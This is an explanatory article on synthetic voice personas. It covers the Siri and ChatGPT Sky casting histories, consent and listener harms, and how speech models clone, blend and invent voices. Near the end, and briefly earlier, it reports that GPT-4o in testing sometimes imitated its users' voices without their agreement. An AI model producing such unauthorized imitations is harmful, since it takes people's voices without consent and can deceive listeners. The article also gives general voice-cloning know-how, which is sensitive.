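# Synthetic voices that resemble real people and the ethics of voice persona design

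## What a voice persona is and whom it can harm

A voice persona is the designed character of a product's voice: its sound, its manner of speaking, the age and accent it suggests, and its personality. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and many automated telephone lines all have one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice conversation and dictation.

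Two people may have a complaint about a voice persona: the person it sounds like, who may never have agreed to lend a voice to the product, and the listener, who may trust it or rely on it too much. People easily confuse the two complaints because a voice that copies somebody famous can also mislead the public. But they have different causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the other.

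### The parts of a voice

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes one speaker from another when both say the same words at the same pitch and loudness. It depends largely on the shape of the throat and mouth and how the vocal folds vibrate. It lets a person recognise a sister on the telephone from a single "hello".

Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, loudness, pauses and stress of speech. "You're leaving" can be a statement, a question or a reproach, depending only on its prosody. Software can now transfer prosody from one set of words to another. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model that translates speech into another language while keeping the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

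The scripted personality is what the assistant says about itself and the attitude it takes, including how formal it is, whether it jokes and how it deflects awkward questions. When journalists asked Siri in 2013 whether a real woman was behind its voice, it repeatedly answered, "this is about you, not me," according to WRVO's *Siri, Who Are You?* (2013). Somebody at Apple presumably wrote that line. In newer systems, developers write general instructions instead of lines. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that developers set an agent's tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. They choose the voice separately. Tone and pace are part of prosody, so one written instruction can now change both how an assistant talks and its personality.

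The three parts affect one another. Susan Bennett, the actor who voiced the first American Siri, told The Hustle in *A Q+A with Susan Bennett, the original voice of Siri* that listeners heard "a bit of an attitude" in it because her own acerbic humour came through and because she was tired by the end of four-hour sessions. She said that with the iPhone 5s, Apple processed her recordings until the voice had more of a smile in it and less snark, which changed the character without changing the speaker. Listeners have since gained some of that control. Brome (2026), in *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*, reported that owners of some iPhones can adjust the speed and "expressiveness" of Siri's voice.

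As a rough guide, timbre links a voice to a particular person, while prosody and script have the most influence on a listener's feelings. But a good impressionist can evoke a film star mostly through rhythm and phrasing, even with a very differently shaped throat.

### From assembled recordings to speech models

Companies gave machines voice personas well before the machines could converse. In the early 1970s, customers of the First National Bank of Atlanta would not use its cash machines. The bank put a smiling girl's face on them, named her Tillie the All-Time Teller, and hired Bennett to sing her jingle. Bennett says customers stayed away because people did not yet trust computers, and she credits Tillie with making these the first successful cash machines in the United States. Her account is one performer's recollection of an advertising campaign, but it shows how early a company used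 a friendly voice to overcome people's distrust of a machine.

Actors in those days recorded whole sentences. By the early 2000s, telephone-menu companies wanted sentences that nobody had recorded, so they asked actors to read nonsense such as "Say the shrodding again" repeatedly, changing one vowel each time. The actors had to keep their pitch, tone and pace constant, and Bennett wore a belt over her vocal cords that measured how consistent she was. Engineers then cut the recordings into syllables and single sounds and joined them in new orders, a method called concatenation.

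Siri's voice was a refined version of this. In 2017 Apple described how its engineers built one. They first look for a professional whose voice is pleasant, intelligible and suited to Siri's personality, and for the iOS 11 voice they went through hundreds of candidates. The actor records 10 to 20 hours of material, from audiobooks to navigation instructions to jokes. Software slices the speech into half-phones, which are halves of individual speech sounds, and gets one to two million of them. When Siri has to say something, one program works out the pronunciation and predicts a suitable prosody, and another searches the store for the sequence of fragments with the lowest total cost:

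$$\text{cost} = w_t \sum_n T(u_n) + w_c \sum_n J(u_n, u_{n+1})$$

Here *T* measures how far a fragment *u* departs from the predicted pitch, length and spectrum, *J* measures how badly it joins the next fragment, and the two weights *w* set how much each fault counts. From iOS 10, a neural network estimated *T* and *J*, which made the speech smoother. The fragments were still recordings of a person, so a company that wanted this kind of voice had to get someone into a studio for days, and that person had at least the chance to ask what the work was for.

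Voice assistants built on large language models began as chains of separate models. The original ChatGPT voice feature used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read the reply aloud. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, note that such a chain ignored cues like tone and pacing. The language model would have received the same text from a user who muttered "great" in despair as from one who cheered it. OpenAI's next system, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model to take in and produce sound, which kept much of the information that transcription had lost. It still waited for silence before answering, and often treated a pause for thought as the end of the user's turn.

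GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it takes in and produces speech at the same time. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to talk, wait, interrupt or say "mhmm", and it passes harder questions to a larger text model while the conversation continues. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode, including on how natural the exchange felt. Google's Gemini 4 Live followed on December 2, 2026. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that its delay before speaking is 0.39 seconds, less than a third of its predecessor's, and lists new voices with local accents from six countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil.

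Google and OpenAI differ over whose voice a product may have. Google's launch gave developers more than 2,000 preset voices (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*) and a tool for custom voice replication. ChatGPT offers nine voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards that stop GPT‑Live from imitating a real person. Businesses must apply through OpenAI's sales staff for a custom voice. Since the end of July 2026, OpenAI has also added a software-detectable watermark to supported GPT‑Live audio, which can help establish that a recording is synthetic but does not settle whether the voice belongs to a real person.

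### Clones, soundalikes and digital replicas

A voice clone is a synthetic voice made from recordings of a particular person to sound like that person, with or without that person's permission. Apple's Personal Voice, released in 2023, lets people clone their own voices if they are at risk of losing their speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles) or a similar condition. They can then keep making calls in a voice similar to their own.

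A soundalike is a voice that resembles a known person's but comes from someone else, or from no single person. The resemblance may be deliberate or accidental. A digital replica, in law, is a realistic computer-generated representation identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance. Statutes define the term differently, so the same audio file can count as a digital replica under one law but not another.

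Take a well-known film star, and four companies that each want an appealing assistant.

Suppose a company signs a contract with a woman, records her and sells an assistant that speaks in her voice. The assistant's voice is a clone, probably a digital replica too, and she has agreed to it. The remaining question is which products, languages and sentences her consent covers, and for how many years.

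Another company builds the same thing from her published interviews without asking. The result may sound identical to the licensed version. Copying without permission can even happen unintentionally. When OpenAI tested its GPT‑4o model in 2024, the assistant at times imitated the voice of the user speaking to it, as DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) recounts. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks the company evaluated. The episode fits the definition of a clone poorly because nobody had set out to clone those users, but they had not agreed to the imitation.

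At a third company, the casting director hires an unknown actor who speaks in her natural voice, but the public hears the star. The product is both a clone of the actor and a soundalike of the star. Both women have something at stake, since the actor presumably wants to be able to sell her own voice. Scarlett Johansson's objection to a ChatGPT voice called Sky belongs in this category. HotHardware's *OpenAI Warns ChatGPT's Voice Mode Could Make Us Emotionally Reliant On AI* reports that she found the voice "eerily similar" to hers after she had turned down an offer from OpenAI. Much depends on whether the company sought the likeness.

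The fourth company has software generate a voice that belongs to nobody. This mostly solves the problem, but there are many people in the world and a limited number of ways to sound. Among a few thousand invented voices, some will accidentally resemble a real person closely enough for friends to remark on it. A listener cannot tell by ear which of the four methods produced a voice.

These cases differ in how closely the voice resembles a real person, where the recordings came from, and whether the use was permitted, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of harm. The licensed clone, for example, wrongs the star least even though it resembles her most closely.

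### The person copied and the person who listens

A person whose voice appears in a product without their real agreement can lose control over what that voice says and where people hear it. They can also lose income, either the fee they would have charged or later work that goes to the synthetic version. Words they would never have spoken, or a lasting association they don't want, can damage their reputation.

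Bennett's experience involved most of these harms, although no listener was deceived. ScanSoft, a maker of telephone speech systems that later became Nuance, hired her in July 2005. For a month she read nonsense for four hours a day, five days a week, at an hourly rate. She believed she was recording general telephone voices. In October 2011 a fellow actor emailed to say that the new iPhone sounded like her. Apple had never contacted her, and it never paid her. Karen Jacobsen and Jon Briggs, the original Australian and British Siri voices, had also recorded for ScanSoft and had no agreement with Apple. According to Bennett, none of them knew their recordings would be used for Siri, and one of the Siri actors became severely depressed over it. Bennett kept quiet for two years, partly because she feared that typecasting would end her career and partly because she feared Apple's lawyers.

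But Bennett had signed a contract that in effect let ScanSoft use her voice anywhere. She calls what happened a mixture of "being misled and being naive", and she says that Siri opened a new career for her and that she is grateful. Her case therefore illustrates loss of control better than theft. She signed before anyone had explained what the recordings were for, and so lost control of her voice and missed the income from its most valuable use.

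Siri's users, meanwhile, were not harmed by the arrangement. They knew they were talking to a phone, and almost none of them had heard of Bennett, so they could hardly form a false belief about her. Apple did keep the source of the voice secret. WRVO reported that the company would not confirm Bennett's identity even after an audio-forensics expert engaged by CNN said he was "100 percent" certain of the match. By Bennett's account, an Apple employee also asked one of the actors to stay anonymous so that people could imagine whoever they liked on the other end. One might call that a mild illusion, but nobody appears to have been harmed by relying on it.

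Listeners face different dangers, which arise even when the voice doesn't resemble any real person. A voice can deceive them about who is speaking, or about whether the speaker is human. It can lead them to overtrust a system, relying on it more than its accuracy justifies. It can also make them emotionally dependent on the system, meaning that they rely on it so heavily for emotional needs that its absence causes distress or it crowds out other support.

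A voice model that will not impersonate anyone can still encourage a lonely user to depend on it. OpenAI assessed these two risks separately in its safety testing of GPT‑Live. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), when testers attacked early versions of the model that had no safety training, its handling of voice cloning and impersonation already complied with company policy, but emotional reliance was among the areas that needed work. OpenAI reports that the model's safety score for emotional reliance was later 0.91 on synthetic spoken prompts designed to be difficult, compared with 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode. On hard examples from real users, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a difference that was not statistically significant.

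These scores grade the model's replies against a policy. They do not count people who became attached, and they cannot show how much of the risk comes from the sound of the voice and how much from the words. The closest evidence about actual listeners is older and weaker. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes the system card's remark that, during early testing of GPT‑4o, OpenAI's staff noticed users whose language "might indicate forming connections with the model". OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to begin longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance when it launched GPT‑Live. The example therefore establishes that a voice can pose a risk to listeners without copying a real person's, but not how often the harm occurs.

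The two wrongs can occur together. A swindler who clones a man's voice and phones his mother for money has used the son and deceived the mother. In the GPT‑4o tests, the same user was both the person copied and the listener. But a performer's consent, however full and well paid, does not protect a listener who grows dependent on the voice she licensed. Clearly announcing that the speaker is a machine may spare the listener a false belief, but it does not remedy the wrong to an actor who never agreed to be that machine's voice.

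## How a company chooses an assistant's voice: the dispute over ChatGPT's Sky

OpenAI released Sky, one of ChatGPT's first five voices, in September 2023 and withdrew it in May 2024, after Scarlett Johansson said it sounded like her. OpenAI then defended itself by publishing an account of how it had cast its voices, which is the main reason outsiders know in some detail how Sky came about.

### From a brief to five voices

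According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company worked with independent casting directors and producers in early 2023 to write criteria for the voices. They wanted a voice that "feels timeless", an approachable one that inspires trust, and a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice with rich tone". They also looked for actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages. Apart from the rich tone, these criteria mostly describe how a listener should feel, and they don't address whether the assistant's answers would deserve the listener's trust. The casting directors had to judge by ear which speakers had the intended effect.

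The call for actors went out on May 10, 2023. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) reports that the flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old. In under a week, more than 400 people sent in recordings of themselves reading ChatGPT replies on subjects such as mindfulness, travel plans and the user's day. The casting team picked 14, then cut the list again before presenting its favourites to OpenAI. OpenAI staff reviewed the voices "from a product and research perspective" and chose Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The company flew the five actors to San Francisco to record in June and July.

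These actors knew far more about the job than Susan Bennett did when she read nonsense for what became Siri. OpenAI says it discussed the product, its limitations and its risks with each of them before they committed. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on how its models behave, told the Post that she played the actors AI versions of their own voices and let them withdraw if the idea made them uncomfortable. OpenAI says it pays them above the top market rate for as long as it uses their voices.

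Siri's actors spent many hours in the studio. Voice Engine, the model behind ChatGPT's first voices, can read any text aloud in a person's voice from a 15-second sample, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Because recording has become so easy, a company's main decision is whose voice to use.

Jang had started on the assistant's personality long before the auditions, with a film director OpenAI hired to help. She wanted ChatGPT to refuse clearly but gently when a user asked "Will you be my girlfriend?", and the director suggested that it call itself "a cheerleader, not a participant" in romantic matters. The name Sky was also part of the design, and the voice actress's agent said it signalled a cool, airy and pleasant sound.

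### Altman's approaches to Johansson

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. Samantha has no body, so Scarlett Johansson plays her entirely by voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called *Her* his favourite film about AI.

On September 11, 2023, Altman spoke with Johansson and her team about her becoming a voice of ChatGPT. By then, OpenAI had finished recording the five actors and was two weeks from releasing their voices. The company says he invited her to be a sixth voice and that she declined through her agent a week later. Johansson describes a bigger offer in her statement, which Quartz printed in full. She says Altman wanted to hire her to voice "the current ChatGPT 4.0 system" and thought her voice would comfort people and help them feel at ease with AI. The two accounts may describe the same conversation,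 since an offer to be one of several voices can sound like an offer to be the main one when the chief executive makes it himself.

OpenAI released the five voices on September 25. People noticed the resemblance immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI asked to use Scarlett Johansson’s voice* (2024) quotes a Washington Post article from that month that said Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson" and mentioned *Her*. Johansson did not complain publicly for almost eight months.

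Altman approached Johansson again on May 10, 2024. OpenAI says he told her team about the coming launch of GPT‑4o, the company's new model, and asked whether she would reconsider becoming an additional voice in the future. Johansson says this call came two days before the demonstration, though by OpenAI's dates it was three. She says the system was public before she and Altman could talk.

In the demonstration on May 13, the assistant spoke in Sky's voice, but GPT‑4o gave it much more expression, and many viewers thought it was flirting. *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'* (Grantham-Philips, 2024) describes one video in which the assistant complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie" and another in which it answered praise with "oh stop it, you're making me blush". Altman posted the single word "her" on X that day.

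The same actress had voiced Sky throughout, but Sky's manner had changed a lot since someone wrote the line about the cheerleader. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the flirtation was not preset and that the model reacted to how people spoke to it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). The change in manner may be why a likeness that drew a passing remark in September became a scandal in May, since a husky voice that giggles and flirts is a stronger reminder of Samantha than one that reads out answers. The demonstration also had a far larger audience, and Altman had just pointed that audience to the film.

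OpenAI says it was in talks with Johansson's team from May 15. Her lawyers sent two letters asking exactly how the company had made Sky. Just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday, May 19, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the voice. It said that Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different professional actress, and that it would not name her, to protect her privacy.

Johansson published her statement the next day. She wrote that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman would pursue a voice her closest friends could not tell from hers. She also wrote that his post had insinuated the similarity was intentional, and that OpenAI had agreed only "reluctantly" to take Sky down. Altman replied that the voice was not hers, that OpenAI never intended it to resemble hers, and that the company had cast the actress before contacting Johansson. He apologised for not having communicated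 better. OpenAI's original post about its casting had left out his approaches to Johansson, and the company added a mention of them on May 22.

### What the Washington Post found

That same week the Post reviewed documents that OpenAI had supplied and interviewed people involved in the casting. It reported that the flier contained no request for a clone of Johansson and that OpenAI had hired the Sky actress in June 2023, about three months before Altman first called Johansson. The actress's agent, who spoke anonymously, said her client had told her that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The Post's reporters listened to short recordings from the actress's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

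The recordings make it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from the film's soundtrack, a guess some people had made online. A laboratory at Arizona State University later judged Sky's voice and Scarlett Johansson's "similar but likely not identical", according to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024).

The evidence about motive is weaker. OpenAI decided which documents to share. Sky's actress could report what people had said to her, but she was presumably not present when they compared her with the other finalists. She also said that nobody who knows her closely had ever compared her to Johansson. That is believable but proves little, because people close to her hear her voice as her own, while the relevant listeners are strangers who know Johansson from films. Jang told the Post that Sky sounds nothing like Johansson,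 apart from a shared breathiness and huskiness, but she had spent countless hours listening to Sky's actress, so her judgment has the same weakness.

The dates show that OpenAI did not hire the actress as a substitute after Johansson turned it down, but they don't explain why it preferred her to the other finalists or why it used Sky in the May 2024 demonstration. By then Johansson had already refused, a national newspaper had pointed out the resemblance, and OpenAI had four other voices to choose from. OpenAI says Altman did not follow the casting closely. Jang said that Altman was on a world tour for much of it and that Murati alone made the decisions. Murati has said she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison. As Michigan Public noted, nobody outside the company knows whether Altman privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration.

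### Two readings of the same facts

A critic of OpenAI can accept everything the Post reported and still argue that the company wanted a voice like Johansson's, even if nobody said her name at the casting. On this reading, a company whose chief executive loved *Her* chose for its talking assistant, from hundreds of voices, a breathy and husky one that reminded people of Samantha, the assistant Johansson voiced in the film. It tried to hire Johansson, released the other woman's voice a week after Johansson refused, and then promoted that voice with the film's title. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, asked in the Post why a company with no interest in Johansson's likeness would contact her days before the launch.

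In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, Casey Newton argued that after Johansson declined, OpenAI went ahead with a voice as close to hers as it could get. He wrote this before the Post's report, and his account is hard to reconcile with the hiring date.

The same phone calls also support OpenAI's best defence. If Altman had believed that he already had a good copy of Johansson's voice, he would have had less reason to ask her twice to provide an additional one. Wanting a star after casting somebody else is also ordinary in film. Ars Technica's *Sky voice actor says nobody ever compared her to ScarJo* (2024) points out that Jonze replaced the actress he had first hired as Samantha with Johansson. Altman's "her" post could have meant that talking to a computer now felt as it did in *Her*, which he had praised in an interview the year before for how it imagined people using AI.

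The Post's evidence makes it fairly unlikely that OpenAI commissioned an imitation of Johansson's voice. It is much weaker evidence against the milder charge that OpenAI noticed a resemblance and was happy to profit from it. Even on the innocent reading of his post, Altman invited the public to connect his product with a character who exists only as Johansson's voice, a few days after he asked Johansson for that voice and did not get it. OpenAI would have lost very little by using the Juniper voice for the demonstration instead.

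### How a brief can aim at someone without a name

A casting brief rarely needs to name a performer to find a similar voice. A team that wants a voice like Samantha's but prefers not to write that down can ask for a woman in her thirties with an American accent, a low, slightly hoarse voice and an amused, unhurried delivery. It can write an audition script in which she asks about the user's day. If one applicant in fifty sounds like the star, 400 submissions will include about eight who do, and the person choosing only has to prefer one of them. That person may not realise why the voice seems right for an assistant.

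But a team that has never heard of the film could write the same brief, because most companies want an assistant to have the warmth, charm and ease that Jonze wanted from Samantha. The brief's adjectives and the absence of a name are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone had a model in mind. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as messages between colleagues, reference clips they shared, or the way they advertised the result. Defector argued that OpenAI could have kept hinting at the film as long as it never explicitly invoked it, and that it lost that protection with Altman's post.

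OpenAI's customers can now generate a voice from a written description, without casting an actor. OpenAI's guide for developers explains how to specify the voice's accent, apparent age, pitch, timbre, texture, pace and how feminine or masculine it should seem. The guide tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and to "describe the qualities themselves". This rules out explicit requests for imitation, but a customer could follow the instruction and still evoke Samantha by describing her voice without naming her.

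### Gender and accent

Critics objected to how companies gendered their assistants long before Sky. In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations' culture and science organisation, criticised the "hardwired subservience" of assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which spoke in female voices by default and stayed docile even when users insulted or harassed them. This criticism combines two separate design decisions, making a female voice the default and writing a servile script. The reaction to the GPT‑4o demonstration was mostly about the script. Desi Lydic of *The Daily Show* joked that men had obviously programmed the assistant to flatter men.

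ChatGPT users now choose a voice before their first spoken conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*. The list describes each voice by temperament and gives no gender. Cove, for instance, is "composed and direct", and Vale is "bright and inquisitive". This avoids a default voice but doesn't address deference, which depends on how the model behaves and could be just as bad in a man's voice. Callers also have no choice when a business builds its own telephone agent, because the business picks one voice for all of them.

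Accent raises a similar question about whom a company imagines as its standard speaker. ChatGPT has added voices for Brazil and for speakers of French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, usually in pairs. Developers who use OpenAI's tools can specify a regional accent and its strength. An accent can make an assistant easier to understand and more familiar, but listeners can also hear where the imaginary speaker comes from, and they may apply their prejudices about that place to the assistant.

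### After Sky

Johansson does not appear to have sued. In May 2024, Ars Technica found no public sign that she intended to, although lawyers thought she would have a fairly strong case. TechRadar's August 2026 retrospective, *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered*, ends its account with her lawyers' letters and the removal of the voice. Without a lawsuit, no judge has decided whether Sky's voice was too close to hers, and OpenAI has not had to produce its internal messages. The public will probably not learn more about the company's motive than the Post reported.

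OpenAI described the withdrawal as a pause, but Sky is still missing from ChatGPT's list of voices in late 2026, while Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper remain. The actress behind Sky said that the backlash sometimes felt personal, "being that it's just my natural voice". If OpenAI pays her only while it uses her voice, she may also have lost income because she sounds like someone more famous. Johansson had good reason to object, but withdrawing Sky put part of the burden on an actress who had done nothing wrong.

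OpenAI said in its 2024 account that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". In October 2025, after the actor Bryan Cranston complained about likenesses in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the company went further and said that all performers and individuals would have the right to determine "how and whether they can be simulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

OpenAI's current rules for customers are more specific. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using someone's likeness, including their voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers who generate a voice from a description may not reproduce any person's voice without express consent and must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. If someone sues over such a voice, OpenAI will not cover the customer's costs. Customers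 who make a voice from recordings must also upload a clip of the speaker reading a consent statement.

None of these rules would clearly have prevented Sky. The usage policies and service terms bind OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI cast Sky itself. The 2024 principle applies to the company, but it covers only deliberate mimicry, which OpenAI denies. The Sky actress could have read the consent sentence truthfully because the voice was her own. To catch a case like hers, a company would have to play a new voice to strangers before release, ask them who it reminds them of, and decide in advance what it will do if many give the same name.

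## How speech models copy, blend and invent voices

A company that casts an actor, as OpenAI did for Sky, at least knows whose voice it is using. Speech models can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, mix several people's voices, or invent a voice from a written description. Each method can produce a voice that sounds like someone the company didn't have in mind.

### From text to sound

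Digital speech usually contains at least 16,000 numbers per second, too many for a model to process efficiently over a long sentence. A program called a tokenizer therefore compresses recordings into tokens, short numerical codes that each cover a fraction of a second. A language model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones, as a text model predicts the next word. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into sound.

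Google's *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), an early example, combined semantic tokens, which mainly capture what someone is saying, with acoustic tokens, which capture the fine detail of the sound. A version with only acoustic tokens kept the speaker's voice but babbled. The full system could take three seconds of a stranger's speech and continue in the same voice with new sentences. A speaker-recognition program choosing among 291 people identified the right one in 92.6 percent of these continuations. When AudioLM received only the semantic tokens of a recording, it reproduced the words, but the program identified the original speaker just 3.2 percent of the time, so the semantic tokens evidently held very little information about who was speaking.

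AudioLM continued speech but could not read out a given text. Microsoft's VALL-E could. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, had it predict each new token *c* from the text's phonemes *x* (the units of sound that make up its words), the tokens *c̃* of a three-second voice sample, and the new tokens so far:

$$p(c \mid x,\tilde c)=\prod_t p(c_t \mid c_{<t},\tilde c,x)$$

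The model continues the sample as if it were the opening of a recording, and the most likely continuation is more speech by the same person. A second model then fills in finer acoustic detail. Earlier systems had learned from dozens of hours of one speaker or hundreds of hours of several, while VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of speech by more than 7,000 speakers. It could also copy a sample's emotion and acoustics, so an angry sample could produce angry speech and an echoing one could produce speech with an echo.

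A company usually wants the voice without the anger or the echo, so newer systems handle the three separately. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A customer might supply a recording of a woman and ask the system to read "Your train leaves at nine" cheerfully in her voice.

A language model takes the sentence and the instruction, generates a short plan of the delivery, and then predicts 25 tokens for each second of speech, choosing every token from a list of 16,384. ByteDance's engineers trained the tokenizer partly on speech recognition, which encourages the tokens to keep words and prosody and to drop the sound of the particular speaker. Another program reduces the woman's recording to a speaker embedding, here a list of 192 numbers that represents how she sounds. The decoder receives both. Starting from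 random noise, it works towards a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment, and a final program converts that into audio. In symbols:

$$g=E(r),\qquad s\sim p(s\mid i,y),\qquad \hat{x}=F(s,g)$$

Here *r* is her recording, *g* her embedding, *i* the instruction, *y* the sentence, *s* the tokens and *x̂* the finished speech. Her recording affects only *g*, so if the customer swaps in another person's embedding, the model produces the same sentence in that person's voice, spoken in much the same way. For a closer copy, the customer can also give the decoder part of her recording to continue, which supplies details that the 192 numbers miss.

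### Where the voice comes from

In fine-tuning, engineers take a model that can already speak and train it further on one person's recordings, traditionally hours of studio audio. Alibaba's engineers first train the model on equal amounts of speech from the new speakers and general speech, so that it keeps its range, and then adjust only the part that renders the sound, using the new speakers alone (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*). The resulting voice can go well beyond what the actor recorded. In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on one speaker in a single language and found that the voice carried over to ten.

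When a fine-tuned voice accidentally resembles a celebrity, the likeness usually comes from the voice actor, as it did with Sky. An audit of the recordings would not reveal the resemblance, because the recordings match the contract.

Cloning needs much less material. Hu and colleagues' system can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. It can either reduce the sample to an embedding or continue from the sample and its transcript, which preserves prosody better. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, found that samples of 20 to 30 seconds worked best for their Turkish system, and that about two minutes of extra training brought the clone considerably closer to the speaker. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes two settings, one that copies a speaker's timbre, accent and cadence, and another that also copies the delivery and the sound of the room.

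A cloned voice may resemble people other than the person it was meant to copy. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) gave the speech model StyleTTS2 voice samples from 15 people who were not in its training data, then compared each output with the voices of the other 14. The closest of the 14 had an average similarity score of 0.91, and the researchers' own filter treated anything above 0.86 as a match. This is probably partly because the similarity score is too forgiving. But many people do sound alike, so an accurate copy of one person's voice will also resemble other people's.

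Blending works on the embeddings. Since these are only lists of numbers, a developer can average several people's and give the result to the decoder. Engineers usually compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *n* embeddings have equal length and every pair has similarity *s*, then the similarity of their average to each of them is

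$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)s}{n}}$$

With *s* at 0.2, an average of two voices scores 0.77 against each of them, and an average of ten scores 0.53. Real figures will differ, since the decoder may not reproduce the average exactly. Still, a blend of two actors could easily remind listeners of either one, while a larger blend resembles each contributor less. The average may also happen to be close to the voice of someone who wasn't in the blend.

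A customer can design a voice using only a description, such as "a low, slightly hoarse woman's voice with a Scottish accent". In TTSonic, a separate model converts the description into a speaker embedding, and the rest of the system works as before. *VoiceSculptor* (2026) uses a language model to turn the description into a sample of speech in an invented voice, which a cloning model then copies.

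An invented voice may still sound like a real person. *Active Learning for Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Informative Sample Collection* (2025) found that speakers invented by a model differed from the real speakers in the data but lay in the same region of the embedding space. Developers want this because a voice from far outside that region might not sound human, but it also places invented voices close to those of real people.

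Models also invent less variety than the descriptions suggest. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) designed 120 voices with different combinations of pitch, pace, timbre and accent, but kept only 50 after filtering for diversity. Saygili and colleagues started from 5,000 descriptions and kept 2,752 voices after removing near-duplicates. These filters compared the invented voices with one another, not with those of living people. A company could run the same comparison against recordings of famous performers, but this would miss resemblances to anyone else.

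### Separating emotion from identity

Xiang and colleagues' system accepts plain-language instructions about emotion, role and speed, and tags that add a laugh or a sigh at a particular word. *VoiceDesigner* (2026) describes edits that make a speaker sound happy while keeping their identity. In practice, changing a voice's emotion tends to disturb its identity, and vice versa.

Speech models can have trouble separating emotion from speaker identity, partly because the same features of sound carry both. *DUET* (2026) points out that models represent the two through overlapping cues such as pitch, energy and timing. A high, quick voice may belong to an excited person or to one who always talks that way. *AgentSteerTTS* (2026) identifies two resulting faults, which are drifting timbre and emotion leaking in where it should not.

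The training data can make this worse. *SelfTTS* (2026) considers a dataset in which only one speaker is expressive. A model trained on it cannot easily separate anger from that speaker's voice, because every angry recording is in that voice. A customer who asks for anger in a different voice might then hear a trace of that speaker. TTSonic has a milder version of the problem. During training, its engineers always took the tokens and the speaker embedding from the same utterance, so the decoder was never trained to put one person's manner into another person's voice, although customers use it for that.

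The separation between emotion and speaker identity is still good enough to be useful. *DUET* reports a cosine of 0.029 between the directions that change emotion and speaker in a model called F5-TTS. The directions are almost perpendicular, so making a voice sound happier should hardly affect its identity, though this was measured inside the model and not by asking listeners.

Xiang and colleagues tested finished speech by having three systems clone voices while following instructions about style. In English, their system scored 80.45 for following instructions, compared with 64.09 for the older CosyVoice3, and 66.66 for similarity to the original speakers, compared with 68.45. Another AI model produced the instruction scores, and its judgments matched people's only 70 percent of the time on simple instructions. Even so, the new system seems to control style much better than CosyVoice3 with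 only a small loss of likeness.

Even a perfect separation of timbre from prosody would not prevent soundalikes. As Sky's change of manner suggests, a customer could keep a licensed timbre and adjust the prosody until the voice reminds people of someone else.

### When GPT-4o imitated its users

The Decoder's article *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes one of the rare voice imitations in OpenAI's 2024 tests, in which GPT-4o shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

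OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-4o sometimes copied the user's voice, but the model's design suggests a possible cause. GPT-4o takes its assigned voice from an audio sample in the system prompt, and the user's speech follows as more audio. Because the model predicts what sound comes next, it can continue the user's voice instead of the assigned one. AudioLM was designed to continue recordings of unfamiliar speakers in their own voices.

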